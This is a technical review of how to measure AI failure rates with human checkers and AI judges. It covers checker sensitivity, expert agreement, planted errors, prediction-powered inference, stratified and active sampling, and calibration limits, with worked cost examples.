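Sensitivity also depends on the type of error. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports on a randomised trial in a children's emergency department, where clinicians reviewed 58 AI-drafted summaries before signing them. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported claims the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. Their sensitivity was therefore 82% for unsupported claims and 27% for wrongly expanded abbreviations, though with 22 cases the second figure could plausibly be anything from 11% to 50%. No discrepancy in the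 final records was rated seriously consequential, so the clinicians may have been missing the errors that mattered least.

Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. After adjustment, their first-choice diagnoses were right 18 percentage points less often than the other group's. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases dropped by about 37 points.

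Human review worked better in one study, where it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, cites the study.

Outside medicine, most of the evidence is errors that got through. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. These filings show that professional penalties don't make people check everything, but we can't use them to estimate sensitivity (the share of errors that checkers catch) because nobody knows how many fabrications lawyers removed before filing.

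Published research also contains many errors that reviewers missed or let pass. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers ran an AI checker on 60 randomly selected AI papers, many of them heavily mathematical, and examined the 316 possible errors it flagged by hand. They confirmed 263, more than four per paper. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* reports that AI checks of recently published cancer guidelines found invalid scoring formulas and wrong definitions of tumour stages that expert reviewers had missed.

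Human labels can be wrong even when they serve as the answer key. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital administration, describes a comparison in which an AI system and human reviewers extracted the same data for quality reports. They agreed 90% of the time, and the human was wrong in 4 out of 10 disagreements. A team that treated the human answers as correct would have counted those human mistakes against the AI.

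### How far experts agree

If nobody knows the right labels, a team can still check whether two experts give the same ones. But raw agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare. If two of the experts from the earlier example independently checked the same 10,000 answers, they would agree on 98% of them because both pass almost everything. Each would flag about 108 answers, but only about 7 of these would be on both experts' lists.

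Statisticians therefore use *kappa* (κ), which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For these two experts it is about 0.06.

Few studies directly measure how closely experts agree about AI output. In *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations*, teachers rated ten practical exam exercises for medical students, half of them written by GPT-4o. Their agreement was 0.65, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.73, on a related scale where 1 also means perfect agreement. That is moderate agreement, and the study was small. The teachers also knew this teaching material well, so they might agree less on harder material.

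### Rechecking, planting and adding checkers

The cheapest remedy is to recheck every alarm. In the example, rechecking 108 alarms costs about $1,800, compared with $167,000 for the original 10,000 checks. If the second check sorts them all correctly, the team has 8 confirmed failures and an upper bound of about 0.18%. A second expert who is no more accurate than the first would keep about 6 of the 8 real failures and 1 of the 100 false alarms. That removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lowers the overall sensitivity from 80% to 64%, and the team has to use 64% when calculating its bound.

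Rechecking can overturn most of what a first check flags, or very little of it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes written by three commercial AI scribes, which draft medical notes from recorded consultations. A panel of two AI models tried to refute 5,898 candidate errors, and only 618 survived. Because the panel was instructed to refute errors, it probably discarded some real ones too. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two mathematically trained experts reviewed 29 proofs that an AI check had flagged and confirmed errors in 26 of them.

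Rechecking flagged outputs doesn't find the failures that checkers missed. The same two experts also reviewed 18 proofs chosen at random from 371 in a category that the AI check had accepted. Even if all 18 were sound, up to 15% of the 371 could still contain errors. When failures are rare, rechecking accepted outputs is a very slow way to find out what the checkers miss.

A team can measure its checkers' sensitivity, the share of failures they catch, much more cheaply by planting known failures among the outputs without telling the checkers which ones they are. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the team would need about 100,000 checks, costing $1.7 million, to come across 100 real failures. Having experts check 100 planted ones costs about $1,700, plus the work of making them. If the experts catch 80 of the 100, their true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 71%. If the team uses that figure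 and splits the 5% risk of error between measuring sensitivity and measuring the failure rate, its upper bound on the failure rate after n checks that find no failures is about 5.2/n. For 3,000 checks, that is 0.17%.

The planted failures have to resemble the real ones, which is hard to guarantee. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes, but the figure ranged from 67% for mathematical mistakes to 54% for wrong cross-references. The differences were larger in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), where researchers planted seven different errors in copies of one project and had seven AI models grade each copy. Six of the seven graders gave a zero when invented data was described as downloaded. None of the other errors changed the marks substantially, not even a headline finding that contradicted the results.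 Planting only invented data would therefore have made the graders look much better at catching errors than they were.

Adding a second checker for every output is the expensive option. In the 10,000-answer example, it costs another $167,000, plus about $3,300 for a third person to settle the roughly 200 answers the two disagree on. The team can expect to catch between one and two more of the ten failures, but may catch fewer because experts tend to miss the same failures.

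The next table assumes that each checker catches 70% of failures. In the last column, 20% of failures are invisible to everyone, and each checker catches 87.5% of the rest.

| Checkers per output | Cost for 3,000 outputs | Caught if misses are unrelated | Caught if 20% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | $100,000 | 91% | 79% |
| 3 | $150,000 | 97% | 80% |
| 5 | $250,000 | over 99% | 80% |

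Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found both effects among AI reviewers, which make the same two kinds of mistake as people. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, so pooling helped a lot. But all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. (Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also accumulate when reviewers pool their findings.)

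People also tend to miss omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains why in the case of legal work. A reviewer can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing in a draft points to a controlling precedent that it leaves out, so the reviewer can find the gap only by redoing the research. A second and third reader of the same draft will therefore add little. One person working from the original sources might find the omission, but that check would take much longer.

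Shared blind spots also distort a popular shortcut for measuring sensitivity, which is to compare what two checkers find. Suppose each finds 20 failures, and they have 16 in common. The second checker caught 16 of the first one's 20, which suggests a sensitivity of 80% and a total of about 25 failures. But this calculation can't account for failures that neither checker could see, so the true sensitivity may be much lower.

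If the team does know the sensitivity, spending the money on new outputs is usually better than checking the same outputs twice. With a sensitivity of 70% and a budget of $100,000, the team could have two independent checkers review each of 3,000 outputs, which gives an upper bound of 0.11% if both find every output clean. Checking 6,000 outputs once each lowers the bound to 0.07% if all are found clean.

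### When experts disagree about what a failure is

So far we have assumed that a checker's verdict is either right or wrong. Sometimes two experts see the same facts in an output and still disagree, because they have different ideas of what the model should have done. There is then no single true label, so sensitivity and false-alarm rate have no clear meaning.

The three alarms that the mathematicians overturned were of this sort. They concerned two propositions about numbers in Euclid's *Elements*. The AI check compared the proofs with a fuller published one and flagged them for leaving out the case of cubes. The experts pointed out that the statements to be proved did not ask for that case. Code review has the same difficulty. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku approved 28 faulty code changes, although it described the defect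 in 16 of those reviews. It may have approved those 16 because it did not treat the missing behaviour as part of the request. If so, the disagreement is about what the request required, and a more observant reviewer wouldn't settle it.

Checkers also commonly disagree about severity. In *To Err Is Human*, the human reviewers called 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive and the AI checker called 76, but only 62 were on both lists. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared physicians with two versions of an AI judge on the same 100 draft replies to patients. The physicians found errors in 57 drafts and the AI judges in 43 and 36. But the physicians recorded 16 problems of communication and readability, while the judges recorded 37 and 32. Whether the extra problems are false alarms depends on whether a confusing message to a patient counts as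 a failure.

Such choices can change the reported failure rate by more than the sampling error. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the AI scribes' notes. The figure was 24.8% when they excluded invented identities and dates, since a linked patient record would have supplied the real ones. They note that omissions make up 54% to 86% of errors in other published audits but 23.1% in theirs, and that differences in method alone could explain a gap that large.

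Even with several experts checking each output, the failure rate depends on how the team combines their verdicts, as with Doctronic's prescription renewals. Suppose all experts would reject the same 1% of a model's outputs, and half of all experts would reject any given output in another 4%. With three experts per output, the failure rate is 4.5% if one objection is enough, 3% if it takes a majority, and 1.5% if all three must object. The rates differ because each rule defines failure differently, so checking more outputs would not remove the difference.

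The team should therefore treat the rule as part of its definition of a failure, and state it with the result. For a drug-dosing assistant, it might count an output as a failure if any expert objects, since one competent pharmacist's doubt is reason enough to stop. For the tone of a customer email, a majority seems sufficient. The team should also publish how often the experts disagreed before they discussed their verdicts, because the single label left after adjudication doesn't show how much they disagreed. The code-review study did this for findings it called "beyond the objective". Agreement was only κ = 0.20 before adjudication, and the paper describes the resulting count as its least certain.

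## How many human checks can an AI judge replace?

An AI judge costs a small fraction of what an expert charges to mark an output, so teams would like it to do most of the checking. They usually compare the judge with experts on a sample and, if the two agree often enough, rely on the judge alone from then on. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that this uses the expert labels only to approve the judge and then discards them. A team can get more out of the same labels by also using them to correct the judge's errors in the estimate. The number of checks this saves depends on how good the judge is and how rare the failures are.

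### High agreement can hide a large bias

An AI judge that agrees with experts on 95% of answers can still misstate a model's failure rate by five percentage points. The rate will be five points too high if all the mismatches are false alarms, and five points too low if they are all missed failures. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, in general, agreement of r allows a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. The bias can differ between models, so at 95% agreement a ranking is safe only for models whose true failure rates are more than ten points apart. Separating models two points apart would take agreement above 99% on each of them.

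A fairly accurate AI judge can still rank models badly. Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama-3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU's questions right, to grade the ten models that led the benchmark in July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly wrong. When the judge's answer is wrong, a model loses a point for being right, and better models lose more points this way because they are right more often. In the extreme case, every model in a group correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right and some of those it gets wrong. If the questions are yes-or-no, the judge then ranks the group in exactly the reverse of the true order.

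Errors unrelated to the model's quality do much less harm. In another test on MMLU, a simulated judge was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, and the ranking barely changed. So a team needs to know how the judge errs on the outputs of the model it is evaluating, and it can only find out by having experts check some of those outputs.

### Correcting the judge

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a few expert labels with many AI judgements in such a way that the judge's bias cancels out. For a failure rate it works like this:

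1. The judge marks every output in a large pool.
2. Experts check a random part of the pool, without seeing the judge's marks.
3. On those outputs, the team subtracts the experts' failure rate from the judge's. The difference is an estimate of the judge's bias.
4. The team subtracts this bias from the judge's failure rate for the whole pool.

Suppose the judge marks 12% of 100,000 answers as failures. Experts check 500 of the 100,000 answers and find 40 failures, or 8%, while the judge marked 65 of the same 500, or 13%. The judge's rate is five percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 12% − 5% = 7%.

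Because the sample is random, the judge's rate is the same on average in the sample and the pool, so the two cancel and leave the experts' failure rate, however bad the judge is. But a bad judge still makes the estimate less precise. Suppose that in the example the experts and the judge both marked the same 35 answers as failures, the judge alone marked another 30, and the experts alone marked 5. The corrected estimate would then have a 95% margin of error of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points from the 500 expert labels alone.

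The remedy is to apply only part of the correction. With a weight λ, the estimator is

estimate = H + λ × (J_pool − J_sample)

where H is the experts' failure rate in the sample, and J_sample and J_pool are the judge's rates in the sample and in the pool. A weight of 1 gives the calculation above, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight is the failure rate among the answers the judge marked, minus the failure rate among those it passed. Here the experts confirmed 35 of the 65 marked answers and found failures in 5 of the 435 passed ones, so the weight is 54% − 1%, or 0.53. The estimate becomes 8% + 0.53 × (12% − 13%), about 7.5%, and the margin drops to 1.8 points. Experts working alone would need about 870 checks to get that margin.

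The method also works better with weak judges than the Rogan-Gladen correction does. When Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models, weighted prediction-powered intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time, however weak the judge. But prediction-powered inference requires expert labels on outputs from the model being evaluated, so each new version requires a new set of labelled outputs.

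### How many human checks remain

With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

variance = σ² × (ρ²/N + (1 − ρ²)/n)

Here σ² is the variance of a single expert mark, which is p(1 − p) for a failure rate p. The judge marks N outputs, and experts check n of them. The correlation between the two sets of marks is ρ, and ρ² is the share of the variance in the experts' marks that the judge's marks predict. That share averages out over all N outputs, but the rest averages out over only the n that experts check.

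Let n* be the number of checks that experts would need on their own for the same precision. With a judge they need

n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N)

As the pool grows, this falls towards n*(1 − ρ²) but not below it, because more AI judging can't replace the part of the experts' judgement that the AI judge doesn't predict.

Kim calculates how many human checks are needed alongside an AI judge to match the precision of 200 human checks alone, which is a margin of about four percentage points at a failure rate of 10%. If ρ² is 0.7, 65 human checks are needed with 2,000 AI judgements, and 100 are enough with only 400. Even with a million AI judgements, about 60 human checks would still be needed. The table gives the same calculation for other judges and includes the cost of the human checks, assuming each takes five hours at $100 an hour.

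| ρ² | Human checks with 2,000 AI judgements | Human checks with unlimited AI judgements | Cost of human checks (2,000 AI judgements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | $100,000 |
| 0.3 | 145 | 140 | $72,500 |
| 0.5 | 106 | 100 | $53,000 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 | $32,500 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 20 | $11,000 |

To use the formula, a team has to know ρ² before it starts, so it needs a pilot study. If the pilot suggests 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, the 65 checks are worth about 126 labels instead of 200. The estimate is still unbiased, but its margin of error is about a quarter wider than planned.

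A judge may also be much better on some kinds of output than on others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI judges ranged from κ = 0.17 to κ = 0.86 across 21 aspects. In that case, it makes sense to split the outputs into strata (groups of similar outputs) and have people check more where the judge predicts their labels badly. For two strata of 500 outputs, with ρ² of 0.8 and 0.3, the fewest checks that are worth 200 labels is 94, with 33 in the first stratum and 61 in the second. Checking the same share of each would take about 101. Dividing the checks poorly, with 150 in the first and 45 in the second, would take 195.

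The gain over equal shares is modest because the best checking rate is proportional to √(1 − ρ²), which varies much less than ρ² does. Kim finds savings of up to 12.9% when ρ² is 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, but barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. These savings are worth having if the strata are obvious, but they don't justify much effort to find them.

### A judge no better than the model saves at most half

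A ρ² of 0.7 is possible only if the judge is more accurate than the model it judges. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge's verdicts are wrong at least as often as the model's outputs are, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so people still have to do at least half the checks.

If a judge makes as many errors as the model has failures, half of its alarms are false. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 outputs and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. If the judge catches every failure, all its errors are false alarms, so only 100 of its 200 alarms are real. If it misses 20 failures, it raises 80 real alarms and 80 false ones. With more errors, the share of false alarms rises. A marked output therefore has at best an even chance of being a failure, and an expert has to check it. Even if the judge catches every failure, ρ² is only 0.44 in this example, and it gets close to 0.5 only when failures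 are rare.

Dorner and colleagues also proved that no unbiased method has a lower variance than the weighted estimator, as long as people check a random sample and the method treats the judge as a black box. The saving can be much smaller than half. If the model correctly answers every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right, and some others, the judge marks all of the model's wrong answers as correct and can save at most 11% of the human checks.

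To test the limit, they measured ρ on real benchmarks and calculated the largest saving it would allow. On MMLU, where one model's answers served as the key for grading another's, the saving stayed below half unless a leading model judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below half even when GPT-4 judged Llama-3 70B, a weaker model than itself. On MT-Bench, a test in which experts say which of two chatbot replies is better, the saving with GPT-4 as judge came close to half for some of the six models but never reached it, although AI judges on that benchmark agree with experts 85% of the time. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving slightly. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the saving passed half for Llama-3 70B but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

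These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model being tested. A developer testing its best new model will often have no judge better than that model.

An AI judge can replace more human checks when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the reduction in human checks rises from a factor of 2 to 2/ε. Cutting human checks tenfold therefore requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. That seems realistic for some tasks. For example, a judge that can search a legal database will confirm whether a cited case exists far more reliably than a model can cite cases from memory. Whether the case supports the argument is harder to check, and the judge may have no advantage there.

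### When failures are rare

As a model becomes more reliable, it gets harder for a judge to make fewer mistakes than the model. If a model fails 0.1% of the time, 100,000 outputs contain 100 failures. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 90 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 sound outputs. It agrees with the experts on 99% of outputs, but only 8% of the outputs it flags are failures.

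For pass-or-fail marks,

ρ² = p(1 − p)(s − f)² / (q(1 − q))

where s is the judge's sensitivity, f its false-alarm rate and q the share of outputs it marks. When failures and alarms are both rare, this is close to the sensitivity multiplied by the share of alarms that are real. Here that is 0.9 × 0.08, or about 0.07, so even unlimited AI judging saves only 7% of the labels. The same judge does very well when failures are common:

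| True failure rate | Agreement with experts | Share of alarms that are real | Human checks saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 91% | 80% |
| 1% | 99% | 48% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 8% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Agreement stays about the same down the table while the saving almost disappears. As an extreme example, suppose a model fails 1% of the time and a "judge" marks a random 1% of outputs as failures. The judge agrees with the human checks 98% of the time and its overall failure rate is exactly right, but ρ is zero, so it saves nothing. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can save nothing at any level of agreement below 100%.

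In the earlier calculation, estimating a failure rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value took 96,000 human checks at ten minutes each, which cost $1.6 million. With this judge, it takes about 89,000 checks. That saves nearly $120,000, but the team still can't afford the study. The team also has to choose the right weight for the judge's correction. The best weight is only 0.08. If the team applied the full correction, with a weight of 1, the judge's false alarms would make the variance ten times as large as with no judge.

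As with the Rogan-Gladen correction, the false-alarm rate matters far more than sensitivity. A judge that caught every failure but kept its 1% false-alarm rate would save only 9% of the human checks. With a sensitivity of 90%, the saving rises to 43% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and to 81% at 0.01%.

For certification the method adds even less. If experts check 299 outputs and find no failures, the failure rate is zero both among the outputs the judge marked and among those it passed, so the calculated weight is zero. The estimate and its margin are also zero, and the normal formula fails in the same way. The team has to go back to the rule of three, without any help from the judge. But a mark from this judge raises the chance of a failure from 0.1% to 8%, so its marks can still help the team decide which outputs people check.

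### How much judges save in practice

Dorner and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of prediction-powered evaluation and found that an AI judge rarely increased the effective number of human labels by more than 50%, and never doubled it. A 50% increase means that a third fewer human labels are needed for the same precision.

Machine translation offers more detailed evidence, because an annual competition collects both human ratings and scores from dozens of automatic metrics. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) calculated how many human ratings each metric would save when comparing two systems. They used six datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 translation systems. The saving is again a squared correlation, this time between the differences in human ratings and the differences in the metric's scores, averaged over all pairs of systems.

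| Metric | Human ratings saved |
|---|---|
| Best metric in each dataset (a version of MetricX, COMET or CometKiwi, which are trained to predict human ratings) | 9–19% |
| GEMBA, which prompts a general language model to act as judge | 6–9% |
| BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation | 0.3–4% |

GEMBA appears in only three of the datasets, but in each of them specialised metrics saved more human ratings. On Japanese to English, GEMBA's average scores for the systems had a correlation of 0.985 with people's, but it saved only 6% of the ratings. Averages over a thousand sentences can be accurate even when the scores for single sentences are mostly noise, and prediction-powered inference depends on the scores for single sentences. A team choosing a judge should therefore compare squared correlations with human ratings on individual outputs, not how well each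 candidate reproduces a leaderboard.

The correction did fix the bias. GEMBA alone gave very narrow 95% intervals that contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining it with human ratings gave intervals that contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from the ratings alone.

The metrics save few human checks when comparing two systems, partly because they predict the quality of one translation better than they predict the difference between two translations of the same sentence. Even so, testing the two systems on different sentences increased the variance by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

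Gao and colleagues also warn about very small samples. In simulations with 20 human labels and no real difference between the systems, the standard prediction-powered test found a difference in 7% to 12% of cases instead of 5%. Much of the excess came from estimating the weight and the variances from so few labels. A permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each observed difference to see what chance alone would produce, stayed at about 5%, though it assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically. The usual error bars are therefore not trustworthy in the bottom row of the earlier table, where a judge with a ρ² of 0.9 may reduce 200 checks to 22.

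Accepting some bias can also reduce the number of human labels needed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate together with the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and restricts the last two to a range that is plausible given the human labels. The range is a 75% interval, so it will quite often exclude the true value, but the estimates vary less. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods, and up to about 30% lower when outputs were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. A 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels, which makes the method attractive for tracking a model during development. It is poorly suited to certification, where a bound has to hold even when the assumptions about the judge are slightly off.

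### Can a judge work without any human labels?

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) argues that, in the worst case, signals without human labels provide no information about a model's *calibration*, the match between its stated confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. If a model is right on only 80% of those answers, the gap is ten percentage points. Its calibration error is the average gap over all its answers.

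The proof compares two imaginary worlds in which a model has 99% confidence in every answer. The model is right 99% of the time in the first world and never right in the second. Everything else is identical, including the answers and the judge's verdicts on them. A method that doesn't check answers against the truth must therefore give the same estimate of calibration error in both worlds. The actual error is zero in the first and 99 percentage points in the second, so the estimate is off by at least 49.5 points in at least one of them. A stronger judge or a million more verdicts wouldn't change this, because the verdicts would still be the same in both worlds.

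The logic is sound, but it assumes that nothing is known about how the judge's verdicts relate to the truth. In the second world, the judge passes wrong answers as readily as the judge in the first world passes right ones. A team that has shown its judge catches 80% of failures on similar outputs can dismiss the second world, because such a judge would have marked most of the answers there wrong. AI judges can still be useful, but the theorem shows that using them requires evidence linking their verdicts to the truth, which in practice comes from human labels. Prediction-powered inference uses such labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Wang allows a related exception for access to a model's internals, which can help if it shows that the errors follow a simple pattern with only a few unknown numbers.

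The experiments in the paper add little to the proof. On MMLU, the models' confidence predicted whether they were right, but in most cases its correlation with the size of the calibration gap was not statistically significant. The reported figures imply that several of these correlations rest on just three to five groups of answers, and with so few points even a strong relationship would usually fail a significance test.

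The "tax" in the title concerns evaluations that do use labels. With m labelled answers and an error rate of ε, the error in estimating calibration shrinks in proportion to

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

where L limits how sharply the gap can change as confidence changes. Because of the cube root, halving the margin takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for a failure rate. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 2.8 points for calibration and 0.6 points for accuracy. A more reliable model also needs a finer margin. Leaving out constant factors and setting L to 1, estimating calibration to within the error rate itself takes about 1/ε² labels, or 10,000 at an error rate of 1% and a million at 0.1%. Detecting that a model is miscalibrated by that much takes only about 1/ε, in line with the rule of three.

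Wang also calculates that the number of human checks needed can grow exponentially when models work in a chain, in the worst case by a factor of 1,024 for ten steps if L is 2. This growth concerns calibration and doesn't affect a bound on the failure rate of the finished output. If 299 checks of that output find no failures, the bound is below 1% whether the system took one step or ten.

Evaluators need far fewer labels if they can choose which confidence levels to check instead of taking answers as they come. Wang gives the example of an audit of medical-imaging AI that must establish calibration to within two points in each of ten patient groups, the smallest containing 5% of patients. Random checks would require 1.25 million labels, but the public datasets Wang counts contain only about 700,000. By the same formulas, choosing which confidence levels to check reduces the requirement to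 about 25,000.

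## Does it help to choose which outputs people check, and when they stop?

The judge in the rare-failure example catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of sound answers. If the model fails on 0.1% of answers and people check a random sample, using this judge to correct the estimate saves only 7% of the human checks. If people also use the judge's marks to choose which answers to check, the saving rises to about 83%.

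### Checking some groups more than others

In *stratified sampling*, the team sorts the outputs into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. If stratum h holds a share W_h of all outputs, and experts find a failure rate of r_h in their sample from it, the overall estimate is

estimate = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …

Each stratum counts according to its size, however many of its outputs people check. The variance is

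variance = W₁²S₁²/n₁ + W₂²S₂²/n₂ + …

where n_h is the number of checks in the stratum and S_h is the standard deviation of its pass-or-fail marks, √(p_h(1 − p_h)).

*Proportional allocation* gives each stratum the same share of the checks as it has of the outputs. *Neyman allocation*, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, minimises the variance for a fixed number of checks:

n_h ∝ W_h × S_h

Large strata get more checks, as do strata that mix failures and sound outputs. If every output in a stratum is sound, checks after the first don't change its estimated failure rate.

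Suppose 1,000 of the assistant's million daily answers are failures. The judge flags 900 of the failures and misses the other 100. It also flags 9,990 sound answers.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10,890 | 989,110 |
| Share of all answers, W | 1.09% | 98.91% |
| Failure rate | 8.26% | 0.0101% |
| Standard deviation, S | 0.275 | 0.01005 |
| W × S | 0.00300 | 0.00994 |
| Share of checks under Neyman allocation | 23% | 77% |

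With this allocation, the variance is (0.00300 + 0.00994)²/n, or 0.000168/n. The variance for a random sample is about six times as large, at 0.001 × 0.999/n, or 0.000999/n. Estimating the failure rate to within a fifth of its value therefore takes about 16,000 checks instead of 96,000.

The next table gives the number of checks for other ways of dividing them, at ten minutes a check and $100 an hour.

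| Share of checks spent on flagged answers | Checks needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample without strata | 96,000 | $1.6 million |
| 1.1% (proportional) | 89,000 | $1.5 million |
| 23% (Neyman) | 16,000 | $270,000 |
| 50% | 21,000 | $350,000 |
| 90% | 96,000 | $1.6 million |

Proportional allocation saves 7%, the same as correcting the estimate with unlimited AI judging, because both methods remove only the variation that the judge's marks predict. Splitting the checks evenly between flagged and unflagged answers is nearly as good as the ideal split. But a team that uses 90% of its checks on flagged answers does no better than it would with a random sample, because it learns little about the 100 failures that the judge missed.

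When calculating the failure rate, the team has to correct for the uneven selection. With *inverse-probability weighting*, each checked answer counts as 1/π answers, where π is its probability of selection. In the Neyman plan, experts check 34% of the flagged answers and 1.25% of the others, so a flagged failure counts as 2.9 failures and an unflagged one as 80. On average, the experts find about 308 flagged failures and 1.25 unflagged ones, which represent 900 and 100 failures among the full million answers.

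The estimate is right on average, but a single unflagged failure changes it a lot. About 29% of the time, the experts find no unflagged failures. The usual formula then treats the unflagged answers as perfect and gives an error bar that is too narrow. It is safer to calculate an exact upper bound for each group and add the two, weighted by group size.

Neyman's rule also requires standard deviations that nobody knows beforehand, so a common remedy is to estimate them from a small pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) checks ten outputs from each stratum, then adds half a success and half a failure to the results so that a pilot with no failures doesn't imply a standard deviation of zero. That is sensible when failures are common. In the rare-failure example, though, ten checks with no failures would give an estimated standard deviation of 0.21 among unflagged answers,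 about 20 times the true value. The flagged answers would then get only 1% or 2% of the remaining checks instead of 23%. *TS-Neyman* (2026) updates the allocation as results come in and keeps sampling strata whose variance is still uncertain, but it would also need thousands of checks on unflagged answers to estimate how rare failures are there. When failures are rare, giving flagged answers a fixed share of between a quarter and a half of the checks looks safer than basing the split on a small pilot.

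### Failures are cheaper to find than to rule out

Now suppose the team wants to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and the experts check every flagged answer and find them all sound. There could still be failures among the 99% of answers that the judge passed. The rule of three (an upper bound of about 3/n) still applies to those answers, so the team needs 2,965 clean checks of unflagged answers, compared with 2,995 from a plain random sample. Using the judge saves 30 of these checks, far fewer than the number of flagged answers the experts had to check.

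The team could do much better if it knew the judge's sensitivity. Suppose the judge screens 100,000 answers and flags 1,000, and the experts find all 1,000 sound. If the judge catches 90% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(0.9 × 100,000), or 0.0033%. The 1,000 checks would cost about $17,000. Getting the same bound from a random sample would take 90,000 clean checks and cost $1.5 million.

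But the saving depends on the judge catching 90% of failures. If it catches only 10%, the bound is 0.03%, nine times as high. Sensitivity to rare failures is hard to measure, so a team should certify a model this way only if it has strong independent evidence for the 90% figure.

### Checking where the judge is unsure

Many judges give a probability rather than a yes or no, so a team can choose a different probability of checking each output. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combines this selective checking with prediction-powered inference. Each output's value starts as the judge's prediction J. If an expert checks the output and gives the mark H, the team adds a correction of (H − J)/π, where π was the probability of checking that output. The estimate is the average of these values over all outputs. It is unbiased however bad the judge is, and its variance is lowest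 when π is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on outputs of that kind. The team doesn't know those errors in advance, so the method uses the judge's uncertainty instead.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a survey about Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 election, with a model that predicted each person's answer from their background. For the same precision, the method needed over 85% fewer responses than a survey without predictions. Most of that reduction came from the predictions. Compared with a random sample that used the same predictions, choosing whom to ask reduced the number of responses needed by about 25%. The reduction from selection was similar in a study of protein structures and over 60% in a study of age and income.

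Using a judge's confidence to choose which answers to check is risky when the judge is confident but wrong. Suppose the judge rates an answer as almost certainly sound, so the team gives it a 0.1% chance of being checked. If the answer is in fact a failure, the experts will nearly always miss it, and if they do catch it, it counts as 1,000 failures. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but a team runs its evaluation only once, and that one estimate can be far off.

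Zrnic and Candès therefore mix in some uniform sampling. If the team can check 2% of all outputs and chooses half of that 2% uniformly at random, every output has at least a 1% chance of being checked, and no failure can count as more than 100 failures. Even so, when they trained the prediction model on only ten examples, active selection could do worse than random selection until they retrained the model on the new responses.

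In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use early labels to decide how far to trust the uncertainty scores, and move towards uniform sampling when the scores look poor. They tested this on three text-labelling tasks where GPT-4o had stated its confidence in each label. Sampling directly according to that confidence often gave very wide intervals, while the robust version was essentially never worse than uniform sampling. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) instead learn a smooth curve that sets each output's chance of being checked from its uncertainty. On chest X-rays, one label chosen this way was as useful as up to nearly three labels chosen without it.

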